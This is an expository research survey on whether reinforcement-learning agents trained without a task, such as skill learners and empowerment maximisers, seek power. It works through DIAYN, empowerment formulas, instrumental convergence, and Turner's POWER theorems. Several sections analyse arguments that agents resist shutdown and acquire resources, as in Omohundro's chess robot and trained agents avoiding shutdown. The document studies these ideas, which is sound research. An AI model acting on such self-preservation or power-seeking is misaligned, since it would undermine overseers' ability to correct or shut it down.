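# Whether agents trained for control without a task seek power and preserve options

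## Training an agent without a task, and why it might seek power

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Normally the agent is rewarded for doing a task, such as winning a game or walking forward. For about a decade, researchers have also trained agents with a *task-agnostic objective*, which depends only on general quantities such as the agent's control over what happens or the variety of its outcomes. They hope that an agent with a wide range of behaviours will learn any particular task faster when later given one.

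Researchers who study AI risk separately argue that capable agents with very different goals will tend to stay in operation, keep their options open, gather resources and acquire influence. The question is whether agents trained only for control do the same. These agents maximise one particular quantity. Although "control" and "power" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, researchers still have to show that maximising this quantity leads to *power-seeking*, meaning that an agent chooses actions because they raise or protect its ability to bring about many different outcomes.

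### A robot that gets no goal

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained several simulated robots without giving them a task. The robots included a two-legged runner called the half cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. At the start of each trial, the training program picked one of, say, 50 numbers at random and gave it to the robot. A second program saw the robot's states but not the number, and tried to guess it. The robot earned reward when its movements let the second program guess correctly.

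With only that reward, the half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. Some of the running skills scored well on the standard running benchmark, even though the robot had never received that benchmark's reward.

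The method is called DIAYN, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the main example of learning skills without rewards. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) builds on the approach for four-legged robots, and *UpSkill* (2026) uses the same objective to make language models' responses more varied. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a rival family of methods that rewards distance between the states that different skills reach, because the original objective can leave much of the environment unvisited.

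### States, policies and occupancy

A *state* describes the situation at one moment; for the ant, it is a list of 111 numbers. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In skill discovery, the policy is a single neural network that takes an extra input, a code z. Each value of z yields one *skill*, so the same network produces fifty skills from fifty values of z.

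Most of the theory discounts the future. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies whatever happens t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so that distant events count for less. The same weights define *state occupancy*, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

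ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the probability that the policy is in state s at time t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot starts in a corridor, steps through a door at once and stays in the room behind it. Its occupancy is 0.1 for the corridor and 0.9 for the room. If the door locks behind the robot, those two numbers stay exactly the same. Occupancy records where an agent spends its time and leaves out what the agent could still have done from there, which matters a good deal for any argument about keeping options open.

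### Mutual information, and how it becomes a reward

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. Take two skills, A and B, and let a fair coin choose between them. Before seeing the robot, an observer faces one bit of uncertainty about which skill is running. If A always ends on the left of the room and B always on the right, one look removes the uncertainty, and the mutual information between skill and state is one bit. If both skills wander about in the same way, a look is worthless and the mutual information is zero. In between, suppose each skill reaches its own side 80% of the time. After a look the observer still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. In symbols,

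I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill beforehand and H(Z|S) is what remains once the state is known. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), by Levy and colleagues, gives a helpful picture: the skill is a message, the environment is a noisy channel, and the resulting state is what comes out at the other end. The mutual information then describes how many distinct skills the agent can execute from its start state. One bit corresponds to two perfectly distinct skills, two bits to four.

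The formula doesn't specify which states the skills should reach. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a square grid with two skills, one roaming the top half and the other the bottom half. This scores log 2, the maximum for two skills, but so does a split into left and right halves. A slight difference between outcomes can also be enough, as long as it is reliable.

An agent cannot compute the mutual information directly, because that would require the exact probability of each skill given each state. DIAYN substitutes a classifier q, a neural network that sees a state and assigns a probability to each skill. The reward for being in state s under skill z is

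log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability with which the program draws that skill. In the 80% example p is 0.5 and an ideal classifier assigns 0.8 to the skill that belongs to each side. The robot earns log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 on its own side and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 on the wrong one. The average, 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, is 0.28, which is the mutual information again. A worse classifier gives a lower average, so the expected reward is a floor under the true quantity, and training pushes the floor up.

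One training round goes like this:

1. The program draws a skill code z, with equal probability for every skill, and keeps it fixed for the whole episode (at most 1,000 steps in the DIAYN experiments).
2. The policy receives the current state and z and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
3. The classifier sees the new state without z and assigns a probability to every skill. The program computes the reward from the probability on the correct one.
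4. A standard learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. It also pays a small bonus for acting randomly.
5. The classifier trains on the same states, this time with the correct skill attached.

At first the classifier does no better than chance and the reward is about zero. Then one skill happens to drift slightly left, the classifier learns to link the left with that skill, and the agent starts to get reward for going left under it. That skill drifts further left, and the other skills get more reward elsewhere. The bonus for randomness widens the gaps, since a skill that acts randomly needs some room around it to stay recognisable. In one test Eysenbach and colleagues started the agent in a hallway that opened into a large room. The skills left the hallway, where they overlapped, and spread out in the room. The reward came from being easy to tell apart, though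 an onlooker might well describe the agent as seeking freedom of movement.

The same reward can also discourage an agent from exploring. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) show in *Explore, Discover and Learn* that an agent with N skills can receive a reward of up to log N in a familiar state, but receives zero in a state that no skill has visited. In their maze, most skills learned by existing methods settled in different parts of the first room. They attribute this to how the algorithms estimate the objective, rather than to the objective itself. Their own method optimises the same mutual information and covers much more of the maze.

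The reward includes the term −log p(z), which a programmer might drop because it does not depend on the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues explain why they kept it. Log q on its own is never positive, so each extra step would reduce the agent's total reward, and the best policy would end the episode as soon as possible. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward zero or more whenever the classifier does better than chance, which encourages the agent to stay alive. At least some of such an agent's tendency to stay alive therefore comes from a constant that a designer can remove. The constant does not make every skill avoid ending the episode, however. Falling over ends the hopper's episode, and some hopper skills fell over immediately.

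### The instrumental convergence argument

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The running example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More matter, energy and computing time would let it play more or better chess, so it will try to acquire them. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being chess ("I don't care what the goal is"). The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to this thesis, some means make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range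 of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list of such means includes self-preservation, better technology and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions that keeping one's options open is also commonly proposed, and suggests that many if not all of these means are forms of power.

Bostrom qualified his claim, noting that an agent with no easy way to acquire or use resources may find them not worth the effort, and that competition with equally strong agents complicates the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but that does not mean he would rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness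 and the rule of law.

A skill learner is an agent trained to maximise the mutual information between its skills and the states they reach. It has no task, such as playing chess, but there are two reasons to think the argument still applies to it.

One reason an agent trained without a task might seek power is that it still has an objective, even if that objective names no particular state of the world. Means that help with many goals, such as staying switched on, help with this one too. A skill learner is trained to produce different outcomes for different skill codes, and a robot that someone has switched off produces the same outcome for every code. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, notes that in Atari games avoiding virtual death helps an agent whether it is trained to finish the game or only for curiosity.

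The other, more direct reason is that control may be such an agent's goal rather than a means, because control is what it is trained for. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues along these lines. If a region with many possible actions and a region with few give the same short-term reward, a pure reward-maximiser might be indifferent between them, while an agent with a drive for control prefers the region with many. If that is right, Thorstad's bank robbery comparison is somewhat weaker, since a pure skill learner doesn't value fairness or obeying the law, which could otherwise weigh against control. But the paper reports no experiments, and its agent is a theoretical ideal that is rewarded for reaching states of high control, whereas a skill learner is rewarded for producing recognisable outcomes from wherever it starts. A skill learner's horizon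 is also short, so in DIAYN a resource that would become useful only after step 1,000 is worth nothing.

### Four predictions

The claim that these agents will seek power is hard to test when stated loosely. It combines four predictions, and any one of them could be true of an agent without the others.

*The agent avoids irreversible states.* An irreversible state is one from which the agent cannot return to its earlier state, and an absorbing state is one it can never leave. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an absorbing state in which all of a robot's sensors are broken. The classifier cannot distinguish the skills there, so the reward is zero. Research on related objectives supports the same conclusion. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent's death means a complete loss of control, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*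 (2025) connects task-free motivation with avoiding absorbing states. It is less certain that the agent will avoid irreversible states when there are several and each skill can end in a different one, because the classifier can then still tell the skills apart.

*The agent moves to positions of influence*, such as a junction or a hilltop from which it can reach many places. This behavior depends heavily on whether training rewards using control or having it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker who walks down one of many trails from a peak with one who climbs to the peak and stays there.

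In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) list gathering resources and surviving among the behaviours that theorists have long expected from agents that maximise their control. A fair test needs to compare these agents with others, such as agents trained for novelty, which may also gather resources and survive. Survival needs particular care because of the constant in the reward.

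*The agent acquires skills that do damage.* This prediction does not follow from the other three. If one skill leaves a vase standing and another smashes it, an observer can tell them apart perfectly, so the pair scores one bit, the same as walking left and walking right. Smashing the vase need not give the agent any new options, and it may well remove some. An agent can also collect tools, stay alive and stand at every junction without breaking anything. Damage is possible because the objective contains no term for harm. Some developers now add one, and *COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that put safety constraints on skill learning or steer the skills towards human values. Destructive behaviour is therefore poor evidence of power-seeking, since a robot can be destructive without seeking power.

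The available kinds of evidence can establish different things. A theorem establishes what the best possible policy does in every environment that meets the stated assumptions, but not whether a trained network comes anywhere near that policy. Exact calculations show what the objective favours without any learning error, though only in worlds small enough to enumerate, usually grids with a handful of rooms or objects. Training experiments show what agents actually learn, but a negative result may be due to either the objective or the learning method. In the maze of Campos and colleagues, the skills stayed in the first room because of the learning method, and a different method with the same objective produced skills that left it. Reports of behaviour, such as a robot that learned to throw itself on its face, prove that a skill can arise, but seldom show how often it does or whether the agent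 gained any control by it.

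## Exercising control and holding options are different objectives

An agent can exercise control, like a hiker who walks down a trail, or hold options, like a hiker who stays on the peak. Researchers have used the word *empowerment* for the quantity underlying both objectives, so a paper about maximising empowerment may describe either kind of agent. The two kinds behave quite differently near an irreversible state.

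### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity that any animal or robot could usefully increase, whatever its task. They noticed that achieving many specific goals gives an agent more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and so lets it reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more. In the board game Othello, strategy improved sharply once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

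Counting the available actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent as someone sending a message to its own future. It chooses a sequence of n actions, and n steps later it reads its sensor. Empowerment is the most information that the reading could carry about the sequence:

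E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, S is the later sensor reading, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing among the sequences. Information theory calls this maximum the *capacity* of the channel. It differs from mutual information in the way that a telephone line differs from a phone call. Someone who only ever repeats the word "yes" sends no information, but the line could still carry a conversation.

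An agent's empowerment depends on what it can perceive. Turning a page with the left or right hand counts as one result if the agent senses only which page is open, but as two if it also feels its hands. An agent could therefore raise its empowerment by acquiring better sensors or by moving to a place where its actions have clearer effects. Klyubin and colleagues mention both routes, but in their 2005 experiments they evolve sensors and actuators and do not study movement.

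Empowerment is easy to compute in a deterministic environment. The agent's actions determine the final state, so the only uncertainty about that state comes from the agent's choice of actions. This uncertainty is largest when the agent makes every reachable state equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

### Acting blind and acting with open eyes

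Klyubin's agent commits to all n actions in advance, regardless of what happens along the way, which is called *open-loop* control. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the fixed sequences with *closed-loop* options, which are policies that choose each action based on the current state. Later work calls these options "skills". At a fixed horizon, the change makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but in a noisy one it can reverse which places the agent favors.

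Gregor and colleagues built a grid world to demonstrate this. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a cell that it seldom escapes. Safe moves also fail some of the time, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which colour it is standing on. The researchers computed open-loop empowerment exactly for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square, and lower for longer sequences, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent with closed-loop options can cross the square safely, and in the experiment it learned options that ended throughout the square.

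In a separate noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, 25-step options gave the open-loop agent control over the equivalent of 4.7 distinct states and the closed-loop agent control over 45.9. The exact figures may be off because they come from a version of the algorithm whose reward, according to *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020), is biased in environments with randomness and leads to suboptimal solutions. The chessboard result doesn't have this problem because it comes from an exact calculation and the other version of the algorithm.

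A claim that an agent "seeks empowerment" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the agent may react. On the chessboard, the agent would hide in a corridor under one definition and prefer the middle of the square under the other.

Gregor and colleagues describe both objectives. Most of their paper is about learning as many distinguishable options as possible from a given state. They also describe an agent whose long-term goal is to reach "a state with a maximal set of available intrinsic options". Such an agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning to use them, rather than those where it already has the most control. Their algorithm estimates the empowerment of each starting state, which could serve as the reward for such an agent, but their experiments only train options.

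One of those experiments shows that training options has little to do with preserving them. In a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks, the agent learned to push the blocks into about 1,200 distinguishable arrangements. It can push blocks but not pull them, so a block in a corner stays there. The objective counts that arrangement as one more reachable outcome and subtracts nothing for the arrangements it rules out.

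### Two quantities and three formulas

Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguished holding options from exercising control. Capdepuy calls empowerment a "potential quantity" because it depends on the agent's body, its surroundings and the information available to it, but not on what the agent actually does. The "actual information flow" is the information the agent sends through its actual behaviour. The thesis describes two ways an agent can have no empowerment. Either every action leads to the same sensor reading, as at the bottom of a pit, or readings vary at random and no action affects them, as when an agent is tossed about in a storm.

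In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues restate the distinction for skills. They replace the action sequences in the 2005 definition with closed-loop skills, and the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. Before each step, including the first, the process stops with probability 1 − γ, and S₊ is the agent's state when it stops. The probability that S₊ is a given state is then exactly that state's discounted occupancy.

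*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a particular start:

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀),

where the policy π turns each skill code Z into behaviour, and every code is equally likely. *Potential empowerment* is the most that any set of skills could achieve from that start:

E_pot(s₀) = max_π I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀).

An *empowerment-maximising agent* follows a policy of a third kind. It takes no skill code, and its reward at each moment is the potential empowerment of the state it is in:

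π_pot = the policy that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ E_pot(sₜ).

A skill learner holds the start state fixed and improves its skills. A perfect skill learner attains the potential empowerment of its start state, which is why the two objectives are easy to confuse. An empowerment-maximising agent instead assumes the best possible skills in every state and changes which state it is in, and it may never execute any of those skills. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment as a rating of a state and effective empowerment as a rating of a set of policies.

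A paper's title is not a reliable way to tell which of the two objectives it uses. *Hierarchical Empowerment* defines empowerment as the maximum mutual information between skills and the states they end in, but its agent is a skill learner because it is trained on the skills that attain that maximum.

Ji and colleagues prove that requiring every code to be equally likely does not lower the best achievable score when the code is a continuous number, because the policy can give a useful behaviour a larger share of the range. With a small, fixed number of skills, the requirement can lower the score slightly. In their example with two skills, one of which works only half the time, the best agent uses the unreliable skill on two draws out of five and scores 0.322 bits, while equal use scores 0.311.

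### Two pits, a hall and four rooms

The two agents act differently in a world with only eight states. From the start state, an agent can stay, fall into pit A or pit B, or enter a hall. From the hall, it can stay, return to the start, or enter any of four rooms. From a room, it can stay or return to the hall. It cannot leave a pit. Moves are deterministic, and the observer sees the agent's position after exactly two steps.

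Potential empowerment in this world is the logarithm of the number of possible positions after two steps:

| Where the agent is | Where it can be two steps later | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | start, hall, four rooms, both pits | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| Hall | start, hall, four rooms, both pits | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| A room | start, hall, four rooms | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits |
| A pit | the same pit | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

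The skill learner begins each episode at the start and can score at most 3 bits. Because the world is deterministic, it reaches that maximum only by making all eight end states equally likely. With eight equally likely skills, each must end in a different state, so one ends in pit A and another in pit B. The trained agent therefore falls into a pit in a quarter of its episodes. An agent that avoided both pits would have only six end states and could score at most 2.58 bits, 0.42 fewer, so the falls are not a failure of training.

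The empowerment-maximising agent receives a reward of 3 for every moment it spends at the start or in the hall, 2.58 in a room, and nothing once it enters a pit. It never enters a pit if the discount factor is above zero. POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of the average value an optimal agent could obtain from a state over many possible reward functions, also ranks the pits lowest.

Potential empowerment counts every outcome the agent could bring about, including those it will always decline, so the pits raise it even for an agent that avoids them. A fence around the pits, even one built to protect the agent, would remove two of its options and lower the potential empowerment of the start and the hall from 3 bits to 2.58 each.

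The measure is also sensitive to the horizon. If the observer looks after three steps instead of two, an agent in a room can walk through the hall and the start into a pit. Every state outside the pits then scores 3 bits, so the empowerment-maximising agent has no reason to prefer the hall to a room. The pits still score zero, so the agent still avoids them. Its preference for a central position therefore depends more on how far ahead it looks than its avoidance of the pits does.

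### Why discounting does not help

The skill learner would still have a reason to use the pits if its objective used discounted occupancy, which takes account of the whole future, instead of an observer that looks once. A pit ruins that future, but occupancy measures where the agent is, and an agent in pit A stays somewhere very recognisable forever.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* gives an exact example in which an agent maximizes control by giving up all its options. Ji and colleagues consider a world where a start state leads only to K absorbing states, and skill z goes straight to absorbing state z. An observer sees the agent's state at a random time. With probability 1 − γ, the agent is still at the start, and the observer learns nothing about the skill. Otherwise the agent is in an absorbing state, which identifies the skill. The mutual information between skill and state is therefore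 γ log K, which they show is the maximum for this world. With γ = 0.9 and K = 8, that is 2.7 bits, and the agent reaches it by entering states it can never leave.

Discounting makes the pits more attractive in the world with the hall. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each of the eight skills takes the shortest route to its end state and stays there. A pit skill spends a tenth of its discounted time at the start and the rest in its pit. A room skill must pass through the hall, where it can briefly be confused with the skill that stays there. So each pit skill contributes 2.59 bits to the average, compared with 2.25 for a room skill, 2.23 for staying at the start and 2.15 for staying in the hall. An agent that can also choose how often to use each skill does best by choosing a pit skill 31% of the time, up from 25% in the two-step version. Without the pit skills, its best score would fall from 2.33 bits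 to 1.86.

For the empowerment-maximising agent, the same discounting breaks the tie between the start and the hall. The hall is now worth 2.45 bits, the start 2.33, a room 2.11 and a pit zero, so the agent walks into the hall and stays there. It prefers this junction because more of the world is nearby, an idea that Ji and colleagues generalise in a theorem about central states.

DIAYN gives a reward at every step. If falling into a pit doesn't end the episode, a robot lying in a pit that no other skill uses collects nearly the full reward until the episode ends. Only one skill can use a given pit this way, because the classifier can't tell apart two skills that share it. The danger therefore grows with the number of irreversible states that the classifier can tell apart.

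### What would make the agent protect its options

A skill learner ignores the options it destroys because it doesn't need them to score well. Each DIAYN episode runs a single skill from a fresh start, so if one skill ends in a pit, the next doesn't have to start there. Researchers can change this in several ways, but some changes that seem sufficient are not.

Suppose the agent draws a new skill in mid-episode, so that it runs two skills in a row, each lasting two steps, and its score is the mutual information of both. If the agent uses all eight end states equally with the first skill, it scores 3 bits. The second skill then adds 3 bits from the start or the hall, 2.58 from a room and zero from a pit. That averages 2.04, for a total of 5.04. If the agent avoids the pits with the first skill, it scores only 2.58, but the second skill adds 2.72 on average. The total rises to 5.31, so the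 agent now has a reason to avoid the pits.

The loss of later options makes the agent avoid the pits, but not completely. The best possible plan for the first of two skills chooses each end state in proportion to the number of outcomes available from there: 8 for the start and for the hall, 6 for each room, and 1 for each pit. These add up to 42, so the agent still falls into a pit on 2 draws out of 42, or just under 5%. With three skills in a row, this drops to 0.8%. Each further skill increases the number of outcomes that a pit rules out, so the probability of falling into one shrinks towards zero without reaching it. An agent restricted to eight equally likely skills can't choose a pit that rarely, and it does best by leaving both pits out.

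All of this depends on scoring the later skills. Ji and colleagues analyse a process in which the agent keeps drawing new skills along one trajectory, but the quantity they define measures only how strongly the *first* skill influences everything that follows. Under that score, drawing new skills favours pits over rooms, because later skills lead the agent out of a room and make it harder to tell where the first skill took it, whereas an agent in a pit stays there. They introduce the quantity to study distances in time, and it works well for that, but it would be a poor way to make an agent cautious.

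In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues note that skill learning usually begins from one state or slight variations on it. Training skills from every state the agent visits would show that those begun in a pit earn no reward, but this measurement doesn't change behaviour on its own. If the program trains each start state separately, the best skills for the original start still include entering the two pits, because the bad results recorded inside the pits don't affect them. Behaviour changes when the learning algorithm passes the later loss of reward back to the skill that caused it, as it does if the agent lives one continuous life and maximises its total reward. Without resets, even a crude learner stops learning after its first fall into a pit.

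The designer can give the skill learner a bonus equal to the potential empowerment of the state where its skill ends. In the two-step world, this gives the same sum as a second skill, and again just under 5% of draws end in a pit. Doubling the bonus reduces that to 0.7%. Dropping the skill term leaves the pure empowerment-maximising agent, which never falls in. The drawback is having to estimate potential empowerment in every state the agent might reach. Researchers have only recently managed this in large environments, by training one policy to find good positions and another to supply the skills.

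An agent can also be rewarded for mutual information at every step, without computing potential empowerment over a long horizon. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) distinguish acting so that one's actions are informative from moving to where empowerment is highest, and call these two uses of empowerment "conceptually different". They show that the difference shrinks when the agent adds up one-step mutual information over its whole future. In their grid world, this sum gave high values to states from which many others were reachable and low values to corners and dead ends.

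Their equations can be used to calculate how much foresight matters. At the start of the eight-state world, the agent has four distinguishable moves, two of which lead into pits. With γ = 0, only the present step counts, so the agent uses all four moves equally and falls in half the time. From the same position, it falls in about 22% of the time with γ = 0.5 and about once in 40,000 choices with γ = 0.9. The reward for each step is the same mutual information in all three cases. Only how much the agent's score depends on still having choices later changes.

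## What the power-seeking theorems imply for these agents

Several theorems show that agents with many different tasks tend to keep their options open. An agent trained only for control has no task, so whether the theorems apply to it depends on what replaces the task in the proofs.

### POWER in the eight-state world

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. They then work out how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, on average over many such functions. The POWER of state s is

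POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from s under R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no influence over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. An action seeks power, on this definition, if it leads to a state with more POWER than the alternative does.

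In the world with two pits, a hall and four rooms, let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. As the discount factor approaches 1, only the reward of the state where the agent finally settles matters. From anywhere outside the pits, the agent can settle in whichever of the eight states has the highest reward. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 8/9 at the start, in the hall and in every room. The agent can't leave a pit, so POWER there is 1/2.

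The hall has no advantage over the rooms here, and mild discounting could give it only a slight one. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01, whereas stepping into a pit lowers POWER by nearly 0.4. For a patient agent, differences in POWER therefore mostly reflect changes it can't undo. This gives much stronger support to the prediction that agents avoid irreversible states than to the prediction that they move to junctions.

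### What "most reward functions" means

POWER is an average over reward functions, so it depends on which ones are included. If the single function included gives reward only in pit A, pit A has the most POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore count rearrangements of rewards, so that their result doesn't depend on favouring one set of reward functions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the highest reward in two of them, and Pac-Man does better by staying alive in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers.

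Suppose the futures open to the agent after going right include a copy, up to relabelling of states, of those open after going left. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so going right is at least as good as going left in at least half of all rearrangements of the rewards. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" in their general proof. They also show that when γ = 1, agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

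In the eight-state world, each of the two pits has the highest reward in one eighth of the rearrangements, so together they have it in a quarter. This counts as a tendency to avoid the pits, because the highest reward is elsewhere in most rearrangements. But agents with randomly rearranged tasks would still enter a pit a quarter of the time, exactly as often as the skill learner does when the observer looks after two steps.

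A state with more POWER is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to a junction with three final destinations, and another leads to a junction with only two of those three. POWER is 3/4 at the larger junction and 2/3 at the smaller one. But the larger junction is the right choice for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour unless the extra destination is the best one.

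The proofs assume a finite, fully observed environment and an agent that follows an optimal policy. They also need the symmetry, which irregular randomness in the environment can break. The count of rearrangements does not give a probability because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, some rearrangements may be more likely than others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

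Optimality is a particularly demanding assumption. Turner and colleagues describe a state that leads to three final states, two of which can be reached only by choosing one specific action from a huge number. Another state leads to only two final states, but both are easy to find. The first state has higher POWER, although a learning agent can do more from the second. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses only the policies the agent would follow for each goal. This version relates to POWER roughly as effective empowerment relates to potential empowerment.

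### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, writes that POWER "seems better" than empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the case for this by comparing POWER with the original, fixed-horizon definition of empowerment. In one small world, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so unlike POWER, it does not converge as the horizon grows.

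Another counterexample involves successive choices. In a simplified version, an agent goes through one of two doors and then enters one of two rooms. In the first world the door determines the room, while in the second the agent can choose them independently. Empowerment is one bit in both worlds, whether measured over one step or two, though the second world clearly offers more control. POWER is higher in the second world. If the door and the room each carry an independent random reward and count equally, the agent averages 0.62 per reward in the first world and 0.67 in the second.

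Ji and colleagues use a random stopping time in their definition, which removes the dependence on whether the horizon is odd or even. It doesn't help with the doors, because the observer still sees the agent at only one moment. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment defined over whole trajectories could handle such cases.

The two measures also grow very differently, and this difference matters more for power-seeking. The table shows POWER for independent uniform rewards as discounting approaches zero, and empowerment in a deterministic world where the agent can reach every state within the horizon.

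| States the agent can settle in | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |
| 32 | 0.97 | 5 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

For the average task of this kind, an agent with 32 options gains little from having a thousand. But empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of options doubles, so an agent that maximises it still has a reason to seek more options when they would hardly help with an ordinary task. The number of states the agent's sensors can tell apart limits how far empowerment can rise.

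### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging the parameter can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. If every parameter that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of those parameters share any of these rearrangements, then at least n times as many parameters lead to B as to A.

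The theorem applies even to some very crude rules, such as one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses death, whatever the parameter, because that rule is not retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five first moves. An agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" for at least four times as many rearrangements as it chooses "down". Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will also be more retargetable.

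*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the idea to a trained agent that faces possible shutdown in a new situation. The training rewards don't determine how the agent values states it never saw, so swapping the values of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep revisiting changes none of those rewards. If the discount factor is high enough, the swap turns an agent that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it, because the agent can collect the revisited state's reward repeatedly.

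Relabeling the states doesn't change the mutual information that a skill learner maximizes, so its objective seems to contain no values to rearrange. The nearest equivalent is the skill code z. In the eight-state world, six codes lead to states outside the pits and two lead into them, but a skill learner learns all eight codes rather than settling on one by majority.

An empowerment-maximising agent also has a single, fixed reward function, so there are no rearrangements of it to consider. That reward function makes the agent avoid the pits, and a theorem about most reward functions doesn't help predict this.

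### Every skill is optimal for some task

A result in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* seems to make the theorems apply to skill learners after all. Eysenbach and colleagues treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its state occupancies. Any mixture of achievable occupancies is also achievable, so the points fill a solid with flat faces and corners. They prove that a perfect skill learner uses only policies at the corners. Every corner is optimal for some reward function, so each skill is the best possible policy for some task, even though nobody specified one.

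In DIAYN, while the classifier is fixed, the reward for skill z is an ordinary reward function on states, which the skill is trained to maximise. But the classifier keeps adjusting each reward function to fit the states the skill already visits, so these functions are not drawn at random. A skill that falls into pit A, for example, soon has a reward function that is highest in pit A.

The objective also determines which corners become skills. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that all the skills in use lie equally far from the average occupancy, and that no achievable policy lies farther away. They also prove that, barring coincidences in the geometry, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. One of their example worlds has three states and only two skills. Because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states, most optimal policies may never become skills.

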